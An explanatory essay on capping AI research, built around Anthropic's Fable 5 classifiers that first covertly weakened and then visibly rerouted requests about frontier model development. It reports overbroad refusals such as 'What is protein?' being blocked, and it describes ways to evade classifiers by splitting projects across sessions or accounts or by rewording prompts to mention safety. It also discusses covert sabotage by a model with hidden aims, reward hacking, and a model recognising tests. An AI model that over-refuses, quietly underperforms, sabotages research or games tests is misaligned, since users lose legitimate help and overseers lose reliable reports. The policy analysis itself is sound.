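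*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

where *p* is the predicted probability and the numbers *w* and *b* are unknown. If *y* is 1 for patients who developed the disease and 0 for the others, one way to find *w* is to go through the patients and repeat the step

*w*_new = *w*_old − η(*p* − *y*)*x*

Fitting a logistic regression by gradient descent is the same as training a neural network with a single unit. The gradient for each example is (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the true label and *x* is the input. Language models are also trained by gradient descent, so a filter can't leave medical researchers this basic tool without letting the model read about the central idea of neural network training.

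Current machine learning research overlaps just as much with statistics and the sciences. The 20 papers that Starace and colleagues used all came from a leading machine learning conference, but statisticians and scientists have good reasons to read three of them. One is about variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate exactly. Another is about fitting scientific simulations to data, and the third is about using neural networks to solve the equations of physics.

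Code is even harder to classify. Without comments or descriptive names, the central step of the Muon optimizer looks like any other linear algebra. Programs that schedule deliveries or design aircraft wings adjust a list of numbers to make some quantity smaller, as model training does. A classifier would have to identify a program's purpose, which often isn't clear from the code alone.

A provider could restrict only material on training large language models. That would spare most statisticians and engineers, but it would still allow general textbooks on neural networks, which explain gradient descent, overfitting and how to compare two methods fairly. A broader restriction would remove those books, but if the filter were no more precise than the biology blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, about half of what it removed would be harmless.

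How much usefulness an agent loses under restricted access depends a great deal on what it is for. A customer-service agent needs its company's documents and little else, so a short allowlist barely limits it. A coding agent for data scientists would be nearly useless under the same rules. A cap on AI research would most need to cover agents that work on AI inside a developer, but those agents also need the widest access to code, papers and chips. OpenAI's policy of training without live internet access applies to the research stage, and its models gain broader access once employees start using them for practical work.

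## Can a service recognise AI research and block it?

A provider could restrict what a model does instead of what it reads. When someone asks for help training a large language model, the provider could refuse, pass the request to a weaker model, or require proof of identity.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, by limiting the model's help with developing leading language models. At first it did not tell the users affected. Fable 5 was not an ML-filtered model. Anthropic's system card describes its training data as a mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, and gives no sign that the company left out machine learning. The case therefore shows how a restriction on tasks works, but not how it would work alongside withheld training data.

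### From a flagged request to a weaker model

A request classifier is a separate model that flags requests or answers on a restricted subject. Fable 5's classifier for hacking works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations, screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation. The probe needs little extra compute because the main model computes its activations anyway, and only a small part of the traffic goes to the second model, which needs more compute.

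Anthropic trained the second stage on forbidden conversations about hacking, imitations of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around such filters), and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in one of Claude's apps, the most recent Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Programs that call Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless their developer has turned on automatic fallback.

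The hacking classifier has a good record on obvious cases. In a test that asks a model to attack part of Google's Chrome browser, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But it took an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so the agent had often done a fair amount of work by then. Anthropic does not seem to have published a similar figure for AI development.

Fallback costs users much less than refusal does, because Opus 4.8 is a capable model. Anthropic's card gives these programming scores:

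| Test | Mythos 5 (same model, safeguards off) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, which Opus 4.8 then took over. Fable 5 still scored just 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5, and some of that difference may be chance.

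For the same reason, fallback is a mild restriction on AI research. In Prime Intellect's optimiser experiment, Claude Opus 5 made about two-thirds as much progress as Fable 5, so a researcher whose requests fell back to a model like Opus 5 would still have a useful assistant. Fallback would also work poorly for an ML-filtered model unless the weaker model was filtered too. Otherwise, the service would pass requests for machine learning help to a model trained on the machine learning literature.

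### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic's launch announcement described classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The system card added a fourth subject, developing frontier language models. Its examples were the software that prepares and loads pretraining text, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

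For requests about AI research, Fable 5 would not fall back to Opus. According to the original text, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguards would instead make Fable less effective without the user seeing them. The text listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering (adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction), and fine-tuning a small set of weights, which can produce a weaker version of the model for flagged requests. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

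Weakening a model on one subject turned out to be difficult. In early prototypes, the model's reasoning failed repeatedly, and there were signs that Anthropic's researchers interpreted as apparent distress. The company said the version it launched did not increase those signs. Anthropic has not published measurements of how much worse that version was at AI development, so it is unclear how much the limits would have slowed anyone.

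Anthropic's main reason was that Claude might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But the ban could not stop developers who ignored it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those most willing to do so.

According to the card, the limits also reduce the risk of sabotage by making Fable 5 less attractive for research at other companies that train frontier models. A model with hidden harmful aims could do a great deal of damage by sabotaging that research, and Anthropic would have little ability to monitor it there. Anthropic thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have such aims, so this was a precaution.

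### The reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours, and many were furious. On 10 June, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the limits visible. According to the revised card, dated 11 June, flagged requests about frontier development fall back to an Opus model, as requests about hacking do.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic apologised and explained why it had hidden the limits. It said that visible safeguards have to withstand much more probing, because people can test which requests get through. Hidden ones could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. The company warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

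This trade-off applies to any restriction on AI research. If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, a user can reword the request until the notice stops. To catch the reworded requests, the provider has to broaden the classifier, which then also flags more harmless ones. A hidden limit makes this trial and error much harder, because the user has to judge whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be.

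But hiding the limit makes everyone else's results less reliable. An engineer whose training code fails can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or the provider weakened it. Someone measuring how good Fable 5 is at AI research might be measuring the safeguard instead. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so the provider loses reports that would help it improve the classifier.

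In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends Anthropic's right to keep rivals from using its model to develop their own, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. He argues that a visible drop to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases would be less harmful than a hidden one in 0.03%, because far more people would worry about the hidden limit than it would affect. This seems right for a product that researchers use every day, though ten times as many requests would be flagged, most of them from people doing nothing the provider wants to stop.

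### Why most flags could be false

When a restricted activity is rare, even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.03% of requests are really about frontier development. The classifier catches 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other requests (its false-positive rate). Out of a million requests, 300 are in scope and the classifier flags 270 of those. It also flags about 1,000 of the remaining 999,700, so the share of flagged requests that are truly in scope is

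270 ÷ (270 + 1,000) ≈ 21%

The false-positive rate affects the share far more than recall does. Perfect recall would raise the share only to 23%. The table shows the effect of changing the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per million | Share of flagged requests truly in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,997 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 73% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 96% |

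Anthropic's actual figure of 0.03% was an estimate of the share of traffic its hidden limits would affect, including requests flagged by mistake. If that estimate was correct, the hidden classifier's false-positive rate could not have been much above 0.03%, even if every flag was a mistake. It is unknown how many relevant requests the classifier missed. If at most 300 requests in a million are in scope, thezvi's figure of 0.3% would mean 3,000 flagged requests per million, at least nine in ten of them harmless.

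False alarms would fall mainly on statisticians, university machine learning groups and AI safety researchers, because their harmless requests look more like AI development than a request for a cake recipe does. If people in these fields sent 10,000 of the million requests and received all 1,000 false flags, the classifier would interrupt one in ten of their harmless requests.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents because they send many requests in one session. With a 0.1% false-positive rate and independent errors, an agent that makes 200 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). In the Terminal-Bench runs, after a single flag, Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task. Errors within a session are probably correlated, so fewer sessions would be interrupted than this calculation implies, but those on a borderline subject would be interrupted repeatedly.

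Anthropic's biology classifier shows how broad a filter can be at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to Opus. By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to journalist Ana Maria Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), though the filter still covered virology and toxicology. A cut this large suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary, unless the later version also let through more of the dangerous requests.

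### Research as a series of ordinary requests

AI research is harder to recognise than biology research, which has distinctive vocabulary. Thousands of engineers ask about most of the steps in testing a new optimiser for other reasons.

| Step in the project | What the request looks like on its own | Another reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Write the update rule | Apply a polynomial to a matrix five times | Aligning two 3D scans |
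| Load the training text | Read large files in random order | Analysing server logs |
| Use several chips | Divide a calculation among eight graphics chips | Simulating the weather |
| Run the comparisons | Start 30 jobs and restart any that crash | Running any computing cluster |
| Interpret the results | Test whether two averages differ | Analysing a medical trial |

A classifier that reads the whole session could recognise the project from the combination of steps. To avoid this, a user could send each step in a separate session or from a separate account. If a project has 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of being flagged on its own, the service would flag one step on average and Fable 5 would complete the other 19. The user could reword the flagged step, write it by hand or accept the weaker model's version.

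Splitting a project also has a drawback, because Fable 5 could no longer detect problems that span sessions, such as a learning rate chosen in one session that ruins the comparison in another. A person or another model would have to plan the project, connect the parts and interpret the results. This would suit a rival company whose experienced researchers mostly want faster engineering, but it would hinder someone who needed the model to direct the research much more.

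Disguising a request can be easier than splitting it. thezvi quotes an interpretability researcher, who studies how models work inside, saying that Fable helped with the work as long as the prompts kept mentioning safety and never contained the word "improve". thezvi suspects such stories are mostly jokes, but a user can easily describe the same experiment as making a model either safer or more capable, and a classifier's only inputs are the description and the code.

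The restriction also covered only part of AI research. Anthropic's revised card says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Fable 5 did well in Prime Intellect's experiment that summer, so the classifiers apparently allowed requests to improve the training of a small language model, unless Anthropic had given Prime Intellect an exemption. That is a large gap if the aim is to slow AI progress, because Barnett's work suggests that many improvements need only small experiments. Extending the restriction to such experiments would cover nearly every university machine learning project.

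### Who should be allowed to use AI for AI research?

The best argument for restricting outsiders is that a company's rules have little effect on a developer in another country who is willing to break them. Claude has never been officially available in China, but *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that developers there routinely found ways to use it. Banning an account doesn't help much if its owner can open another, but a classifier applies to every account. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5 to speed up their own model development.

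That prediction, made in the week of the launch, may hold for large projects that mention distributed training in every session, but it seems too strong for work divided into ordinary programming tasks. The developers could still use Opus 4.8 and models from other companies. How much the restriction slowed them would therefore depend on how much better Fable 5 is than the next best model they could get, and that advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a better alternative.

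Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the hidden limits looked like an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology. He welcomed the change when it came, but said it did not fully restore his trust.

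Harm to safety research is a more general problem, and making the limits visible only partly solves it. Researchers who study whether a training method makes models deceptive have to train models, often with the same pipelines developers use to make models more capable. Others need to run a leading model at full strength to learn what it can do. With a fallback notice, researchers know they have a weaker assistant, which protects the validity of their results, but they still lose access to the stronger one.

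Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while denying it to others. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities in a few companies slows science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy lent support to people who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

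Howard's objection is hard to answer if the limits on Fable 5 are meant to slow AI progress overall. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and those limits did not apply to them. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reported METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A restriction that leaves this speed-up in place mainly affects the gap between the leader and everyone else.

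Anthropic's stated concern was narrower and applied to developers with weaker safeguards. If its own safeguards are better, slowing only those developers could reduce risk even while Anthropic keeps its pace. A larger lead might also allow it to spend more time on testing, but the policy did not commit it to doing so. The argument depends on trusting a company to judge both its own safety and its competitors' when it has a financial interest in the answer.

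### Later models and identity checks

It is unclear whether the limits on frontier AI development still exist. The contents list of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 has no section on them, and the card's summary gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the restricted areas. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also named only those two areas as having strong safeguards in Fable. According to thezvi's review of the Fable 5.2 card, Fable and Mythos differ mainly in the same two areas. Anthropic may have dropped the limits, or kept them and stopped describing them prominently.

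The remaining classifiers have become less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considered the safeguards equally robust. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI research with few false alarms, although both subjects are easier to define than AI research.

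There is little evidence about other developers. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal. This makes a competitor less likely to have had an equally strict limit on AI research, but the comparison covered all the filters together rather than that limit alone.

Identity checks could reduce the harm from false positives. Anthropic lets organisations apply to its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program for access with fewer restrictions, but it does not name a similar programme for AI researchers. Such a programme would fit its original concern fairly well, because it could distinguish a university from a rival developer even when both send exactly the same request about distributed training.

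Checking identities would create its own problems. A small research group might wait weeks for approval, or fail to meet conditions designed for large organisations. If Anthropic ran the programme, it would decide which of its critics and competitors could use its best model for research. Approved users could also pass on what they received, as they could with a gated database of papers.

A provider can learn more from an account's whole history than from one request, especially if the user has split up a project. Anthropic requires Fable 5.2 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The stored data could reveal that 20 unremarkable sessions belong to one training project, but many companies don't want a supplier to store their confidential code. Anthropic plans to offer these companies automated monitoring of prompts and answers kept on the companies'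 own systems. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

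## Could the literature be restricted at its source, and who could enforce the limits?

Only whoever runs a model can restrict its searches, the software it uses or the requests it answers. Anthropic could screen requests to Fable 5 because they all passed through its systems. When people run a downloaded model on their own chips, no company sees the requests. A developer that uses its model for its own research can see everything the model does but has little reason to restrict it.

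### Who controls the tools

| Where the model runs | Who controls its search and tools | That party's interest in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider | Mixed: it earns money from customers but may not want to help rivals |
| Inside the company that developed it | The same company | Strong: faster research helps it stay ahead |
| Open weights on rented chips | The user, within the rental company's rules | The rental company is paid either way |
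| Open weights on the user's own chips | The user | Whatever the user wants |

A company's internal agents run on its strongest models and have access to its unpublished code and most of its chips, so they are the most likely to speed up AI progress. The limits on Fable 5 did not apply to Anthropic's own staff. A rule that covered internal use would probably have to come from an agreement between companies or from a government.

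According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to set standards for making their systems safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Sam Altman, its chief executive, hopes developers can agree on common limits. But perplexity measures only pretraining. On OpenAI's figures, it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that time.

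Outsiders would also need a way to check that a company was following the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could review all of a company's code for banned research, and classifiers could screen the inputs and outputs of the company's models.

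Under one of Scher's methods, governments would allow AI chips to run only approved models. A developer could seek approval by filtering machine learning material out of the training data, making the model unlearn the subject, training it to refuse, or testing it. Scher warns that none of these is very robust yet. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. Inspectors would also have to check what an approved model could look up.

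Open-weight models leave much less to inspect. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test reported by The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai could not limit the copies people have already downloaded. Strict hosted services can also push people towards open-weight models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes how Hugging Face asked closed models for help during a cyberattack, was blocked by their safeguards, and used a GLM model instead.

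Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most users of the strongest open models therefore depend on a company with a data centre, and a government could require that company to apply limits. Those limits would affect hobbyists and small groups far more than a firm that owns a few racks of chips.

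### How long a limit on hosted models could matter

If a hosted model won't help with AI research, the obvious substitute is the best open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured its lag behind closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the open model's score. Epoch AI has estimated the average gap on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

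| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
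| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because some of the questions end up in the models' training data. None of these comparisons measures skill at AI research, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

According to Raschka's dates, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5, became available to download on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. The restrictions on Fable 5 could therefore have kept that level of general ability from outsiders for roughly five months at most.

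But the hosted models improved during those months too. If every new hosted model had the same restriction, outsiders would always be a few months behind. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. An open model can therefore handle tasks about 57% as long as the best closed model can (2 to the power −4.4/5.5). Restricting hosted models would hinder outsiders who run long experiments, but it would fall far short of a ban.

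Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had made it pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's strongest model for hacking. This seems too strong for AI research, where a lead of a few months can help a developer build its next model. That lead may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train their models on the answers of American ones. Restricting AI research on hosted models might extend the lead further if it slowed the developers of open models.

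The gap also limits what filtering a hosted model can achieve. Suppose a company removed machine learning from its training data so thoroughly that its new model was useless for research on optimisers. Customers who wanted that help could switch to an unfiltered open model and be only a few months behind. They would be further behind only if the developers of open models filtered their data too. The company's own staff could keep using an unfiltered version, and Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score privately before they release anything.

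### Banning new research and its publication

A government could try to restrict the literature instead of policing every model. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

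The draft also restricts research because better methods would undermine these thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years and could then escape monitoring. They also cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

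Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many places, or of evading the limits on computing
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
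- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to that body for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist or share it, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". Each country would also set penalties severe enough to deter researchers and create a secure system for reporting banned discoveries made by accident.

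A new optimiser for language models could fall into the first category if it saved enough computing. The researcher who discovered it would then have to report it instead of posting it online. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it.

Scher's later paper adds a review before publication. Companies and researchers working close to the restricted areas would submit their results to inspectors, who might use classifiers to work faster. Scher points out that computer scientists often work in public code repositories, and that this would have to change in the riskiest fields. Otherwise a new method could be online for months before anyone submitted a paper about it.

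Enforcing such a ban would be easiest while AI research still depends on people. Scher puts the number who can advance the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that a legal ban would reduce their efforts to 1–10% of the earlier level. Small clusters of chips are harder to police. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Barnett's estimates suggest that half the important pretraining improvements needed no more than eight. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need only a capable model and enough chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

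### What existing law could do

American law already restricts some kinds of knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without government help. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to forbid inventors from publishing or using their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography.

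Cryptography is the closest precedent for restricting machine learning, because both fields consist largely of mathematics and code. Until 1996, American export rules treated encryption as a military technology. The rules hindered companies, but they did not stop the encryption program PGP from spreading abroad soon after its release in 1991.

Congress wrote these laws to control what people disclose, export or patent. Using them to control what an AI model reads or which experiments it runs would be new. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, countries would pass or amend laws where needed to punish prohibited research. No government has adopted the treaty, so it creates no legal duties, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

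### Papers that people have already copied

Article VIII does not call for withdrawing old papers. Scher and colleagues would allow approved, known methods in medium-sized training runs and have inspectors look for new methods. Such a ban would therefore do little to keep an ML-filtered model from learning the basics. PyTorch already contains the Muon optimiser, and copies of it exist all over the world. Deleting them would not be enough, because the weights of every unfiltered open model hold much of the same knowledge.

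Restricting new papers would matter more as time passed. Suppose a few companies kept improving their methods in secret, so that the computing they needed fell to a third each year. To get the same results, someone limited to papers published by the end of December 2026 would need three times as much computing as those companies after one year and nine times as much after two. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes outsiders would discover nothing themselves and nothing would leak.

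Leaks are likely because a valuable method can be short enough for an employee to memorise. The central step of Muon, for example, fits on one line. Scher expects secrecy to delay other groups at first but not to give lasting assurance. Companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a ban on publication would change less than it seems.

Some mathematicians have considered withholding their work for a different reason. *We could starve AI* (2026), a blog post from 31 July, responds to the fear that AI will take over mathematical research. It proposes that mathematicians share all new work in ways that people can read but AI companies can't easily scrape. Papers could still be online, in a system like the Internet Archive's, which lets people read a book on screen but makes it hard to download. The blogger, who has tried using AI on problems in computational complexity, expects that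 AI would then remain very useful for existing lines of work but become much less useful for new ones. This would put mathematicians in a stronger position to negotiate.

Restricting the literature at its source could make it harder for companies to collect millions of papers for training. It would do much less to stop an agent from looking something up, because an agent can read pages in a web browser as a person does. A limit of ten papers a day would make bulk copying impractical, but an agent could still read the 29 papers behind Muon in three days. Mathematicians would also have to avoid pasting their drafts into hosted models that learn from users' data. And frontier models have begun to contribute to new mathematics, so AI companies would have some results of their own to train on.

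Machine learning researchers are even less likely to join such a boycott. Many work for AI companies or want AI to improve, and anyone who published openly while others did not would attract more readers and citations.

### What withholding would cost

AI companies hope their models will help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This research also involves training models, so an assistant with no knowledge of optimisers would take longer to help with it.

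How much it matters to lose AI help with alignment research depends on whether automating that research is a good plan. Scher and colleagues doubt that it is, arguing that early AI systems might be unable to solve the alignment problem, or might not be trying to, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. Someone who agrees would consider the loss minor compared with the benefit of slowing AI progress, but it could be the most serious drawback for someone who thinks people have little chance of solving the problem without AI.

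Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' experiment, does not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, even though its filtered model chose fewer misaligned actions. A team member expects that removing text about misalignment would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers and the public about the risks. For example, a model that had never read about training runs would struggle to explain why a treaty might limit them to 10²⁴ operations.

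The team got better results by also adding about 500 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and reject it. After the same post-training, the model trained on filtered data and these documents chose the misaligned action 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the model with filtering alone. Preliminary results suggest that the documents have a similar effect when the main pretraining data is unfiltered. If that holds up, a developer could get much of the improvement in behaviour without removing knowledge from the model. This would not help with capping AI research, because the model would still contain the knowledge needed to do it.

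Filtering might even make some kinds of misbehaviour worse. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that had never read about reward hacking might be less likely to try it. But if it found such a trick anyway, it would have less context for why its developers disapproved, and might draw a worse lesson about how to behave in general. This is plausible but speculative, because Tice and colleagues tested choices in written scenarios and did not train models in which reward hacking could emerge.

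Scientists and engineers would also lose useful help, because medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, which the draft treaty would protect, all use neural networks. A data filter can't allow a method for one purpose and ban it for another, as a treaty can, because the model needs the same knowledge of gradient descent to help a hospital analyse scans as it does to improve a language model. The model would probably also get worse at neighbouring subjects, as happened with biology when Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine.

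### Filtering first and teaching later

A developer could reduce these drawbacks by withholding the knowledge from only some users. A coauthor of *Deep Ignorance* has suggested training one filtered model and making two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, with ordinary post-training. The developer would train the other version further on the withheld text and offer it only to registered users, such as professional biologists. Millidge's plan for machine learning adds a check of the filtered model before anyone trains it on the subject.

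The extra training should be cheap. Even if teaching the subject properly cost a thousand times the earlier estimate of $250 for one pass through a year's papers, it would add little to the cost of developing a leading model. But anyone who had the filtered weights could do the same training at the same low cost, so the plan works only if the developer keeps them private.

Testing the filtered model before teaching it the machine learning literature should make it harder for the model to deceive its developers. But the result may not hold after that training, which changes the weights and can expose the model to descriptions of the tests. The developer would have to test the model again, when it would be better at recognising a test. Millidge proposed leaving the test protocols out of the extra training, but this would help only if the model couldn't look them up.

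The second version would also be a target for theft, and Scher thinks AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced government. The developer's own researchers would be among those with the best claim to approval, and they are the most likely to use the model to build a more capable one. Slowing AI progress would require an outside body to decide which of their projects the model could work on.

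Splitting the model does not solve the problem of advice to the public, because most people would still use the version that knew little about AI. The developer could remove only research papers, textbooks and code, and leave in news, history and policy debates about AI. That might be enough for a model meant to be bad at AI research. It would suit Millidge's purpose less well, because public debate about AI often covers how developers test their models and what they fear finding.
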